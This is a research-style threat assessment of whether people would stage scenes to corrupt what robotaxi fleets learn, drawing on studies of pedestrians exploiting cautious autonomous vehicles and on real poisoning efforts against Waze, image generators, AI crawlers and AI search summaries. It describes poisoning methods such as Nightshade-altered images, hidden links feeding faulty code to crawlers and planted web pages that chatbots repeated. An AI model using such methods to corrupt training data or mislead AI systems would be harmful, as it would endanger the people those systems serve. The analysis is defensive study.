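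| Pedestrian | Car | Rank in Chicken | Rank in Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Yields | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | Yields | 3 | 2 |
| Waits | Goes | 2 | 3 |
| Goes | Goes | 1 | 1 |

If the car might not yield, a pedestrian who steps out could get either the best outcome or the worst. If the car always yields, the outcomes in the bottom two rows can't happen. The pedestrian then gets 4 for stepping out and 3 or 2 for waiting, so stepping out is better in both games.

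The ranks don't show how much worse a collision is than a short wait. Suppose that going first saves five seconds, and that the pedestrian would give up a million seconds, or about 12 days, to avoid being hit. If *q* is the chance that the car fails to stop, stepping out is worthwhile only when

*q* × 1,000,000 < 5

which means that *q* must be below 1 in 200,000. A driver who stops 99% of the time is nowhere near reliable enough. But if *q* is zero, stepping out is worthwhile however much the pedestrian fears a collision. A car that is certain to yield therefore invites people to step out in a way that a merely careful driver does not.

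Millard-Ball imagines that by 2050 pedestrians taking advantage of cautious cars have brought Manhattan to gridlock. They cross wherever they like, as long as the car has enough room to brake, and children play basketball in residential streets. The pedestrians in his model have no grudge against the cars and only want to cross sooner.

### Bullying a virtual car on a bridge

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people would take advantage of a cautious self-driving car. In the study, 55 people in the United States each played 20 rounds of an online driving game. In every round, the player and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to get across, so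 they could earn more by going first when the car had the right of way.

For 18 of the players, the car was always cautious and backed off the bridge if they drove onto it out of turn. The researchers called it bullying when a player forced the car back and finished first, or blocked it until the round ended. Sixteen of the 18 did this, all of them more than once. One player called the car "completely submissive". Many evidently knew they were taking advantage, since only 32% of the group described their own driving as fair.

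For the other 37 players, the car retaliated. If a player bullied it, it took the bridge first in the next round and drove so slowly that the player could earn no more than two cents. It cooperated again once the player respected the right of way.

This strategy adapts an idea from economics, the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower makes the best of it. Here the car is the leader. It looks for the strategy *a* that gives it the highest score, *V*(car), assuming that the player makes the best possible response, *b*(*a*), and that the player's score stays at or below a cap:

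maximise *V*(car) when the car plays *a* and the player plays *b*(*a*), subject to *V*(player) ≤ $0.02

If the car ignored its own score, it could punish the player most by blocking the bridge forever, but then it would never cross either. With the cap at two cents, it blocked the player for 18 seconds and then drove on.

Of these 37 players, 31 bullied the car at least once. Fourteen of them stopped after the first time and 17 (55%) did it again, compared with 100% for the cautious car. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the retaliation had no effect (p = 0.0016).

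The game probably exaggerates how readily people would push in on a real road, because players earned money for hurrying and nobody could get hurt. The retaliating car also honked, which may have discouraged some players, although in a later survey they mostly mentioned the lost money. A robotaxi would struggle to retaliate this way, since it may never meet the same driver again and would hold up everyone else on the bridge.

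In the experiment, nearly half of the players who bullied the retaliating car stopped as soon as doing so cost them a few cents, which suggests that they wanted the money and had nothing against the car. A motivated manipulator, who by definition accepts some effort and risk, would probably be harder to deter.

### Real vehicles and real gaps

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tried a similar contest with a real self-driving pod. They wanted to avoid the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot that yields to everyone gets nowhere. Their pod became more likely to slow down as a pedestrian got closer, but there was always some chance it would keep going.

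Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed in front of the pod 20 times. When a volunteer and the pod were on course to meet, the volunteer went first 57% of the time and the pod 43%. The researchers did not test a pod that always yielded as a comparison.

The volunteers were surprisingly unafraid. Their choices best fitted a model in which ending up in the same spot as the pod was only as bad as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox would expect people to consider a real collision as bad as losing millions of seconds. But the pod moved at less than half a mile per hour, and someone on board could stop it at any time, so the volunteers had little to fear.

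The person on board had to make three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The volunteers involved later said they had been testing this person on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard. This is a small example of Millard-Ball's point, since a guarantee that the vehicle would stop encouraged them to test whether it would.

People can differ a lot in how they respond to an automated vehicle. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) describes 224 encounters between 10 people and an automated vehicle on a fixed track, 187 of them with complete recordings of the people's movements. Some people consistently stopped for the vehicle, while others ignored its path even when it warned them. Ten people are too few to show how common either behavior is.

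Experience also affects how people treat autonomous cars. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes a driving simulation in which people met autonomous cars repeatedly and chose whether to yield or pass. They passed more often by the end (p < .001). The cars' software was designed to influence what the human drivers did, so the cars were not simply cautious. This influence worked at first, but people learned to ignore it.

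There is also some evidence from public roads. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) analysed recordings that Waymo had released to researchers. It found 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of the Waymo and 3,172 of a driver cutting in front of a nearby human-driven car. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.6 metres in front of the other cars. The difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds.

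Drivers left gaps of less than five metres less often in front of the Waymo (9.1% of cases) than in front of other cars (14.4%), so they weren't necessarily cutting in recklessly. Some may have been exploiting its caution, while others may have correctly judged that it would brake smoothly. As Alhuraish and his co-authors acknowledge, they could not observe intent, and the Waymo's longer following distance may have affected the gaps. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the cars that cut in were faster or slower than the Waymo, which makes it hard to tell how risky the shorter gaps were.

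The recordings are relevant to fleet learning because they are from a dataset meant for training software to predict how road users move. Training data therefore already includes drivers who squeeze in front of Waymos, though they weren't trying to influence it. Drivers do behave this way and the software should predict it, so including them isn't data poisoning.

### How often people test a shuttle

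Slow automated shuttles have carried passengers in several European towns, often with a member of staff on board. Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, studied about 22 hours of video from shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. They sorted 516 interactions into five types:

| What the other road user did | Interactions | Share |
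|---|---|---|
| Passed alongside the shuttle | 225 | 44% |
| Crossed in front of it | 186 | 36% |
| Changed direction as it approached | 63 | 12% |
| Stopped to let it go | 37 | 7% |
| Tested it | 5 | 1% |

Testing meant deliberately stepping into the shuttle's path, or stepping out of it at the last moment. People did this about once every four and a half hours. They crossed in front of the shuttle 37 times as often, but many of those crossings were proper. In Trikala, people crossed especially often where pedestrians have priority, such as at zebra crossings.

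The 1% figure may be too low. The researchers judged intentions from video, and someone who crosses at a normal pace to see whether the shuttle will stop looks like anyone else crossing. They also left out 117 interactions that didn't fit their categories, including some where something, such as a parked car, blocked the shuttle's path.

If Millard-Ball is right, people should take more advantage of a vehicle as they get used to it. Bjørnskau and colleagues looked for this around shuttles in the Norwegian cities of Kongsberg and Oslo. They expected people to be careful at first and to start exploiting the shuttles after two or three months. They also thought people might later become considerate again, because it seems wrong to bully a weak road user.

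Researchers interviewed 516 pedestrians and cyclists in Kongsberg and 549 in Oslo, some before the shuttles started and the rest over the following months. Only people who met a shuttle more than once a month answered the questions about how they behaved around it, which left 137 pedestrians in Kongsberg.

Most of those pedestrians said they gave way to the shuttle, and there was no sign of growing exploitation. On streets without a zebra crossing, they reported giving way more often in September 2019 than in June. In Oslo, however, Bjørnskau and colleagues found that cyclists became less considerate over time. About a quarter of the few Oslo pedestrians who answered agreed that they often crossed first because they knew the shuttle would stop.

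These results count against the strongest version of the prediction, at least for the first year. But they rely on people's own accounts of how politely they behave, which may be flattering. The shuttles also never went faster than about 12 mph, and people may feel less sorry for a Waymo than for a slow shuttle.

### Griefing and the hidden driver

Moore, Currano, Shanks and Sirkin call the more hostile behaviour "griefing" in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, using a word from online games for deliberately harassing other players. They preferred it to "bullying" because not everyone they saw meant to be violent or demeaning, though someone who holds up a car for fun can still cause a problem for the company and its passengers.

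The researchers put fake lidar and "Driverless Vehicle" stickers on an ordinary car, and the driver hid under a costume that looked like a car seat. Interviews confirmed that pedestrians generally believed nobody was driving. The ten cases of griefing came from four years of such studies and ranged from playful to aggressive. They show that people sometimes harass a car they believe is driverless even when no campaign is going on.

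*Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol, 2022) found much friendlier behaviour on and around a university campus in Sydney. The researchers studied video from 52 drives by a small electric car fitted with self-driving sensors. In 304 interactions, nobody was hostile. Many people stared at the car and some smiled. Three people blocked it for two and a half minutes without noticing, until an older woman persuaded them to move.

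This car had a visible human driver, which may explain much of the difference. The result is also compatible with the shuttle study, because if 1% of people who reacted to the car were inclined to test it, the researchers would expect only about three cases in 304 and could see none by chance. Wang and colleagues also mention earlier hidden-driver studies in which pedestrians tested the car, deliberately blocked it or swore at it, and another study in which pedestrians avoided the car.

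### What drivers say they would do

Surveys can reach far more people than these experiments, but they measure intentions, not behaviour. For *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) wrote an eleven-item questionnaire about bullying other cars and gave it to 998 drivers in China and South Korea. The drivers reported a greater intention to bully automated cars than cars with human drivers. Reported intentions were more aggressive among men than women, younger people than older people, and Chinese drivers than Korean ones.

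In a talk about this research, Liu (2022) contrasted the idea that people automatically apply the rules of politeness to machines with the idea that they remember a machine isn't a person and treat it differently. The survey results fit the second idea better. Drivers may feel that nobody minds if they cut off an empty car.

TechRadar's *Road rage drivers will bully self-driving cars, suggests study* describes a survey by the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear. More combative drivers were keener than others on self-driving cars, apparently because they expected to be able to bully them. These drivers compared the cars to "learner drivers".

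Many people who say on a questionnaire that they would cut in front of a self-driving car may never do it, and others may do it without planning to. Research on why drivers form these intentions is still at an early stage. Wang, Xiao and Liang (2026) argue in *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles* that most studies so far describe the bullying without closely examining the psychology behind it.

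### Complaints to the California commission

Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 public comments on paid robotaxi rides in San Francisco. The California Public Utilities Commission received them between February 2020 and August 2023, before and during the coning campaign. Nordhoff chose the themes by reading the comments, then used a program to count the sentences with at least two keywords for a theme.

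The most frequent themes, with 76 sentences each, were dangerous situations on the road and the lack of a driver to make eye contact with. The next most frequent were congestion and blocked emergency vehicles (52), poor access for disabled people (51) and privacy (42). Another 25 sentences were about the public having no say, with keywords such as "guinea pigs", and 19 were about lost jobs.

These counts are only a rough guide, because the keywords evidently missed many complaints. The program found no sentences about illegal driving, yet Nordhoff quotes several residents who complained that robotaxis broke traffic laws, including one who saw a car run a stop sign.

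The commenters are people who wrote to a regulator under their own names, not people who smashed windshields in masks. Their comments show what people resent about robotaxis, and the complaints about safety, blocked streets and surveillance closely match those of Safe Street Rebel. But the comments can't show how many people with these complaints go on to interfere with a car, or which complaints make that more likely.

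Nordhoff argues that people begin to resist a technology when they feel threatened, and that resistance can range from refusing to use it to sabotage. If so, resentment could in principle lead someone to manipulate a fleet's training, though none of the themes in the analysis concerns this possibility.

### A few seconds now or a software update later

The finding most likely to apply to robotaxis is that people take the right of way when they expect a vehicle to give it up. This seems to be common when it saves time or money, and it doesn't require hostility. Deliberate testing was much rarer, at about 1% of interactions with the French and Greek shuttles. Those shuttles were slow and new to their towns, so the figure may not hold for robotaxis.

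Neither finding is a sound basis for estimating how many people would manipulate what a fleet learns. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi crosses sooner, but someone who stages a scene to influence training gains nothing immediately and must be willing to put strangers at risk. None of these studies measured whether people would plan that kind of hidden harm.

The bridge game comes closest, because what players did in one round changed how the car treated them in the next. But the delay was less than a minute, the car honked to make the connection obvious, and only the player and the car were affected. Researchers could extend the game by retraining the car between sessions a week apart. They could then test whether anyone would give up money in the first session to make the car drive worse for a different player in the second.

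## People who have deliberately fed false data to other learning and routing systems

People have tried to corrupt the data that other systems use, though nobody seems to have tried this with self-driving cars. Residents have sent false reports to a navigation app, artists have altered their pictures to mislead image generators, and an anonymous group has asked website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies. By contrast, hardly anyone who interferes with robotaxis mentions data.

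### False crashes on Waze

Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, chooses routes using the speed of its users' phones and the hazards those users report. By about 2013 it was sending commuters through quiet streets beside a jammed Los Angeles freeway. Some residents told each other they would report fake crashes so that the app would send the traffic elsewhere. When Rogers (2014) described this in *People finding their 'waze' to once-hidden streets*, the traffic was still there. He found nobody who admitted making false reports, although most of the people he interviewed had heard that someone else had.

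Timothy Connor admitted feeding false data to Waze. He was a water engineer at a federal agency and lived in Takoma Park, Maryland, where roadworks had pushed several hundred extra cars an hour onto his street. *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*, a 2016 Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald, says he first complained to the police and the public works department, put up signs with his neighbours, and set out two plastic figures warning drivers about children. A car hit one and someone stole the other.

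Connor had read about the Californian tactic, so he reported a wreck, a speed trap or some other blockage on his street every rush hour for two weeks. That would be about 20 reports if he filed two each working day. He said the reports "didn't do much," and then they stopped appearing on the map.

Waze's spokeswoman, Julie Mossler, said that the next ten drivers on a street will contradict a false report just by driving along it. The app can also detect whether the person reporting a crash is moving. Some neighbours in Los Angeles filed the same false report together to make it more believable, but the company said this could not work for long either. Waze had an obvious interest in saying so, though the traffic in Los Angeles and Takoma Park fits its account.

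False data did work when it seemed to come from many people. Sophos News (2016) describes Israeli students who registered thousands of fake Waze users and used them to fake a traffic jam, as a school project to show what malicious hackers could do. The artist Simon Weckert pulled a wagon with 99 phones through Berlin and, according to MyNorthwest, fooled Google Maps within minutes. Unlike Connor, who had a grievance and only one phone, the students and Weckert wanted to show others a weakness.

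Like the Santa Monica residents who blocked Waymos, Connor wanted a quieter street and tried complaining first. Other people with the same problem kept to legal methods. WGBH (2016) reports that Los Angeles residents pressed the city for speed bumps and no-turn signs. In Portland, Oregon, officials put barrels on a street that drivers were using as a shortcut, and a local publisher said the apps reacted quickly.

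The barrels worked because they were real and drivers' own movements confirmed the obstruction. A scene staged for a robotaxi is more like the barrels than like Connor's reports, because the cones are actually in the road, and later cars will also encounter them for as long as they stay there.

The security writer Bruce Schneier posted about the false reports in *Waze Data Poisoning* (2016), and a reader commented that they expected people to start building real or apparent obstacles to throw off the apps. The San Francisco resident who put out a cone in 2025 to keep Waymos off a dead-end street did roughly that, but openly, with a sign.

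Schneier's title uses "data poisoning" more broadly than usual. A false crash report changes the map for a few minutes, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Waze learned anything lasting from Connor's reports except that he was an unreliable source.

### Artists who use Nightshade

Nightshade is a program that makes changes to a picture that people hardly notice, so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong thing. Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, developed it with their students. On a University of Chicago podcast, Zhao gave the example of a cow photo altered so that a model processes it as an old car. After training on 100 or 200 such photos, the model might respond to a request for a cow and rider with a man in a cowboy hat sitting on the hood of a car.

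It may seem surprising that so few pictures could affect a model that has learned from hundreds of millions. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, point out that the total matters less than the number of pictures of one particular thing. They examined a dataset of 600 million captioned images and found that more than 92% of the concepts in the captions each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images:

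600,000,000 × 0.0004 = 240,000 images

Someone trying to corrupt one concept in an image generator only has to counteract the training images of that concept. Even so, it took 500 to 1,000 pictures with plainly false captions to do this in the Nightshade team's tests. Nightshade adjusts each picture to maximize its influence, and fewer than 100 of its pictures controlled what a version of the Stable Diffusion image generator drew for one prompt.

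The University of Chicago's *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024) reports that the program reached that number in its first five days, in January 2024. Many of those people may have tried it once or never opened it, and its makers probably can't tell how many did. Zheng says that Glaze, their earlier tool for protecting an artist's style, runs entirely on the user's computer, so the team sees none of the pictures. Nightshade is also a downloaded app. If only 1% of the downloads led to regular use, Nightshade would still have 2,500 regular users, far more than the known membership of any group that has blocked robotaxis.

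Artists have financial reasons to use it. Zhao describes Kelly McKernan, an established artist who found that people were typing her name into the image generator Midjourney to get pictures in her style. Within about a year, he says, she was struggling to pay her rent.

Zheng says the makers want to make training on unlicensed pictures so expensive that companies would rather pay for the pictures. "If you use the data ethically, your model is fine," she says. The makers do not want to destroy image generators, and they told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the work before publishing it.

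An artist can benefit from Nightshade even when it fails to corrupt a model. If a company detects the altered pictures and discards them, it stops training on the artist's work, which Shan and colleagues count as a success. But someone staging scenes for a robotaxi fleet would gain nothing if the company discarded the recordings.

There is good evidence that Nightshade works in a laboratory, but no public evidence that it has damaged a commercial model. According to MediaNama (2024), its developers warned that AI companies would eventually find ways around it.

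### Poison Fountain and the Reddit jokers

Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, has a more hostile aim. Its website says that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to Futurism, the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages. AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect text from the web, can follow the links to a practically endless supply of faulty computer code. A model trained on enough of this code might write worse code.

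An insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If that is true, they may know how companies collect and filter training data. But the insider called the project a "weapon" and had good reason to make it sound powerful. The members are anonymous, and there is no public count of them or of the websites that carry the links.

Poison Fountain's members come closer to the motivated manipulator than anyone else discussed so far. Nightshade's makers would stop if companies paid artists, and Connor would presumably have stopped if the traffic had gone away. Poison Fountain's members want the damage itself, because they think regulation alone can no longer work.

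It is unknown whether they have done any damage. Three Monash University academics write in Stuff (2026) that as few as 250 poisoned documents could compromise a model of any size. But those documents have to reach the training data first, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that companies filter and review what they collect. Poison Fountain has also told the companies what to look for.

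A larger and less serious group uses a forum for poisoning AI on the discussion site Reddit. The forum had 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it began, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In June, members posted a made-up story that President Trump had died of rabies after Vice President Vance bit him. The AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the story as fact for a while. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames both the group and the software, which combined its sources badly. Reddit took no action because it considered the forum satire.

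The Reddit group's success probably came through web search rather than training. AI search tools look up web pages when someone asks a question, so a false page can affect an answer without changing the model. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours, which is much too fast for a company to have retrained and released a model. The group's success is therefore weak evidence that its members can change what a model learns. It is good evidence that they want to, though most of the 46,000 followers may only be there for the jokes.

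Some people do this for money. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that sellers of peptides, which some people inject hoping to improve their health, were spamming a Reddit forum to influence chatbots' answers. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash, told AdNews that such a campaign could be poisoning or marketing, depending on one's perspective. A seller profits as soon as a chatbot mentions the product. A rival taxi business might profit if Waymo's cars drove badly, but none is known to have tried to cause this.

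### The same motive at the roadside

The table compares these cases with scenes that someone might stage to influence a fleet's training.

| | Nightshade | Poison Fountain | False Waze reports | Scenes staged for a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Consent and payment for artists | Damage to AI | Less traffic on one street | Unknown |
| People | 250,000 early downloads; number of users unknown | Unknown | One named man; others by hearsay | No known case |
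| Cost of one act | Some computing time | Adding a link to a website | A moment on a phone | A trip, props and a wait |
| Risk of being identified | Low, with little reason to hide | Low for members; websites are traceable | Waze can suspend the account | Cameras on every car |
| Evidence of effect | Strong in laboratory tests only | None known | Very little | None known |
| Open or hidden | Tool public; changes hard to see | Aim public; members anonymous | Hidden until Connor gave an interview | Would need to be hidden |

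Filing false reports online takes much less time than staging scenes in the street. If each of Connor's 20 or so reports took him a minute, the whole campaign took about 20 minutes. Staging 20 scenes at 15 minutes each would take five hours, not counting the time spent waiting for a robotaxi. These durations are guesses, but software can repeat an online act thousands of times with almost no extra effort, while a person has to set up each street scene by hand.

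Connor risked losing a Waze account. The Monash academics say the legal position of people who poison AI data is unclear, and that criminal penalties might apply under American or British computer misuse laws. An artist who alters her own pictures probably faces less legal risk. Someone who stages a scene has to stand in traffic and may appear in the recording meant to do the damage. Police in Denver still can't name a man they have on video, so the cameras are not a perfect deterrent. But he has to turn up in person each time, and the police could catch him on any outing.

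Some of these people could check whether their false data had worked. Connor could look at the map and out of his window, and anyone on Reddit could ask DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead. A person at the roadside sees the car react but can't see whether the recording is ever used in training. Nightshade's users are in much the same position, because Zhao says there is no technical way to prove that a model has trained on a particular picture, yet thousands of people downloaded it. The lack of any sign of success would not put everyone off, at least when an attempt takes almost no effort or money and the person has another reason to make it.

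People online also have more control over what a system learns. An artist can post both a picture and its caption, whereas Waymo does its own labelling and decides what the car should have done. Relabelling doesn't fully prevent this kind of attack, since Nightshade's success rate fell by less than 6% when Shan and colleagues replaced all the captions with software-written ones. The software, like a person, often described an altered picture of a cow as a cow, so the model still learned to connect the word with the misleading image. But Nightshade changes a digital image very precisely, and nobody arranging objects in a street has that much control over what a moving car's cameras and lidar record.

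The possible victims also differ. A corrupted image generator draws a car instead of a cow, while a car in a corrupted fleet could run someone over. Even the Monash academics, who think data poisoning can sometimes be justified as civil disobedience, warn that it may add to the harm it is meant to resist, because people trust AI systems too much. An artist who wants payment for her work has no reason to endanger pedestrians. This is less clear for the people behind Poison Fountain, who describe their project as a weapon, although they have published nothing about cars.

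Some opponents of AI want to corrupt what systems learn, and at least one resident was willing to falsify a map because of the traffic outside his house. The 250,000 downloads and 46,000 followers reflect what people will do at home, at little expense and with little to fear. Far fewer would do the equivalent in front of a robotaxi's cameras, but we can't calculate how many fewer from these cases. Connor is the only one of these people known to have run into an obstacle. After Waze cut him off, he could have tried again from another account, but the Post's story does not mention him doing so.

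## Does willingness to block a car imply willingness to corrupt what it learns?

The known interference would be good evidence of a threat to fleet learning if four things were true:

1. Some people accept cost and risk to act against robotaxi fleets.
2. Some of them plan, repeat what they do and learn how the cars react.
3. Some of them would aim at what the fleet learns, and not only at the car in front of them.
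4. The scenes they staged would get into training, stay there and change how the cars drive.

There is good evidence for the first two but no direct evidence for the third. Anyone who uses the argument to show that manipulators exist has to assume the disputed step.

The fourth is about whether attempts would succeed. A person could stage scenes for a year without affecting how any car drives. Such failures would do no harm, but they wouldn't change how many people would try, since that depends only on whether people think it might work.

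### Risk and planning in the same person

People do take risks to act against the cars. Roy Haselton pointed a revolver at one, and prosecutors charged Ronaile Burton with 17 felonies. But someone can act against them many times without risking much. The man in Denver has egged Waymos about 30 times in front of their cameras, and Stumpf reports that prosecutors don't believe he committed a crime. So far, he seems to have lost only some time and the price of the eggs. He might stop if he expected to go to jail.

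Some people also plan and learn. Jason Carr moved to the sidewalk to rule out another explanation for why Waymos stopped for his shirt, and members of Safe Street Rebel taught themselves to spot driverless cars from a distance.

But these are mostly different people. Those who took the greatest risks showed little interest in the software, while the people who studied how the cars react risked much less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten people who interfere would risk a felony charge and one in ten carefully studies the cars' reactions. If the two traits were unrelated, one person in a hundred would have both, or fewer if careful people tend to avoid felonies. Looking at evidence for each trait separately can therefore lead us to overestimate how many people have both.

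The Denver man comes closest to having both the willingness to interfere with the cars and the knowledge to corrupt what they learn. He traps Waymos with cones, which their software treats as marking a no-go zone, according to Tangermann. He has evidently learned something about how the cars react, but he didn't need to know that they also learn from recordings.

### No reported case of aiming at what a fleet learns

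Searches of news stories and research papers in December 2026 found no reported case of anyone staging scenes to change what a fleet of self-driving vehicles learns. The searches would not have picked up unpublished police files or internal company reports, and they did not specifically target secret operations by rival firms or governments. But a proven case would probably have been widely covered, since even a man throwing eggs in Denver made news well beyond the city.

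The lack of cases may mean that nobody has tried, that someone tried without anyone noticing, or that a company noticed and kept quiet to avoid advertising a weakness. The public record is consistent with all three.

Someone could plausibly try to corrupt what a robotaxi learns. Timothy Connor sent Waze false reports because of the traffic on his street, and the people behind Poison Fountain openly say they want to damage AI systems. But they acted online, and nobody has reported finding a message, payment or confession showing that a robotaxi opponent had the same aim when interfering with cars on the road.

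### Getting a scene into training

Researchers have shown in experiments that corrupted data can change what software does. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on the cameras and software of self-driving cars, reports that an attacker typically needs access to a lot of a system's data to make the whole system unreliable, but can cause one particular mistake with a small number of carefully chosen examples.

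In imitation learning, the kind of learning closest to driving, software learns a task by copying recorded examples. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes itself as the first study of data poisoning in imitation learning. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks* (2026), researchers altered files in a public driving dataset, retrained software that classifies objects, and tested it on clean data. They repeated this with different amounts of corruption.

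The researchers in these experiments chose what went into the training data. A person in the street can't do that, and getting a recording into the data would probably be their hardest step. The company would have to select the recording, and the false lesson would have to survive labelling and testing and outweigh the other examples.

If a company selected one scene in ten for training, and one in ten of those kept its false lesson, only one scene in a hundred would enter training as the person intended. Nobody outside the companies knows the real fractions, which could be much lower, or higher for a kind of scene that a company rarely sees and badly wants examples of.

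A manipulator wouldn't know them either. That uncertainty should discourage anyone who weighs the effort against the likely result, although similar uncertainty hasn't stopped people from using Nightshade.

### Motives and means of each group

The table compares nine groups, using known cases where they exist. For rival firms and states, it relies on what such organisations could do, because no known interference points to either.

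| Group | Reason to distort training | Skill | Persistence | Need for an audience | Could news, police or court records reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners | Weak; most want attention and avoid hurting people | Some work in technology | Months | High | Often, through interviews |
| Neighbours | Weak; they want one place to be quieter | Mostly practical | Months | Low | Sometimes, through lawsuits |
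| Threatened drivers | Plausible; robotaxis compete with them | Good knowledge of the roads | Possibly years | Low | Rarely, if they act discreetly |
| Lone attackers | Mostly unknown | Little shown | Days to months | Varies | Sometimes, after an arrest |
| Crowds | Very weak | None needed | Minutes or hours | Varies | The attack, but few of the people |
| Pranksters | Weak; they want to see the reaction | Often high | Days to months | High | Usually, because they publish |
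| Critics with a commercial interest | Weak; it would spoil their own evidence | High | Years | High | Public tests, but not secret acts |
| Rival firms | Possible, but very risky for them | Very high | Years | None | Almost never |
| States | Possible | Very high | Years | None | Almost never |

Nearly everyone who has explained why they interfered with a robotaxi wanted a result they could see at once. The San Francisco campaigners wanted a picture of a stranded car, and the Santa Monica neighbours wanted the beeping to stop. The man who punched the windows of Doug Fulop's Waymo was furious with the people inside it. Changing a fleet's training would have given none of them what they wanted. Any effect might come months later and in another city, and nobody would know who had caused it. This is the main objection to inferring from protest and anger that people would secretly manipulate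 what the cars learn, and the known cases support it well.

Rival firms and states don't need a visible result. They can wait, and they would prefer that nobody found out. But as far as anyone knows, they aren't the ones putting cones on hoods, so the number of cones isn't evidence of whether they would corrupt what a car learns. Assessing that risk requires other evidence, such as what they would gain and how they have treated other targets.

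Rival firms also have safer ways to hurt a competitor. Barmann reports that in July 2026 Uber wrote to San Francisco officials, blaming Waymo for many of the obstructions behind the July 4 gridlock. Two days after the letter, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for rules requiring companies to "prove it before you deploy it". Whether or not the letter influenced him, it was legal and cost almost nothing. A company that secretly staged dangerous scenes would risk prosecution and ruinous lawsuits, and it would depend on every employee and contractor involved keeping quiet. Any robotaxis it ran on the same streets might also record the scenes.

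A state could be better at keeping such a secret, but it might prefer hacking. Security experts in Hong's story expect attackers to target the systems around robotaxis rather than take over the steering. Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which sells software to carmakers and so benefits from concern about security, says AI has made it much faster to find weaknesses. Changing the labels on a company's servers would also be far more certain to work than staging scenes.

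Drivers whose livelihoods are threatened by robotaxis are harder to dismiss as possible manipulators. They may be angry, like the people who smash windows, but they would also benefit from a fleet that drove badly, even if nobody knew why. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta blames Waymo for its members' falling income. Drivers also work on the same streets as the cars. But the only case that might involve such a driver is the egging in Denver, and the motive there is a guess based on who owns the car.

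Drivers can also fight robotaxis politically. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, refused to renew Waymo's licence and cited the city's taxi drivers as his main concern, according to Hong. Drivers who can keep a fleet out of their city through politics have little reason to sabotage its training. Those in Denver or Atlanta, where Waymo already operates, may feel they have fewer options.

### Open vandalism as evidence of hidden manipulation

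A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. It compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that hidden manipulators exist, and the evidence is the amount of open vandalism:

likelihood ratio = P(vandalism, if manipulators exist) ÷ P(vandalism, if they don't)

The ratio then updates the odds:

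odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If people would smash about as many windows whether or not someone else was secretly staging scenes, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. It may be slightly above 1, since widespread resentment of robotaxis in a city makes both vandals and manipulators more likely.

Suppose someone initially thought there was a 10% chance that manipulators were active, which is odds of 1 to 9. If years of slashed tyres and broken windshields have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the odds become 1.1 to 9, or about 11%.

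Evidence that would be rare without manipulators would change the estimate much more. For example, police might find someone who had set up the same misleading scene for dozens of cars, never touched any of them, and shown no interest in publicity. If the chance of such a discovery were 20% with manipulators active and 1% without them, the ratio would be 20, and the same starting estimate of 10% would rise to 69%.

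Hearing of no cases is also evidence that there are no manipulators. If manipulators were active, there might be a 20% chance that the public would have heard of one by now, which leaves an 80% chance of hearing nothing. If there are no manipulators, the chance of hearing nothing is close to 100%, ignoring false alarms. The ratio of these two chances is 0.8, which lowers the estimated probability of active manipulators from 10% to about 8%.

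These probabilities are illustrative, and other people would choose different ones. But it is hard to find plausible values that make either the vandalism or the lack of known cases strong evidence. The vandalism shows that plenty of people dislike the cars enough to act, which supports the first step of the argument but adds very little support for the third.

### How much the lack of known cases rules out

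Doctors face a similar problem when a complication has never happened in their own patients. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for this case. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/*n*. After 100 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%.

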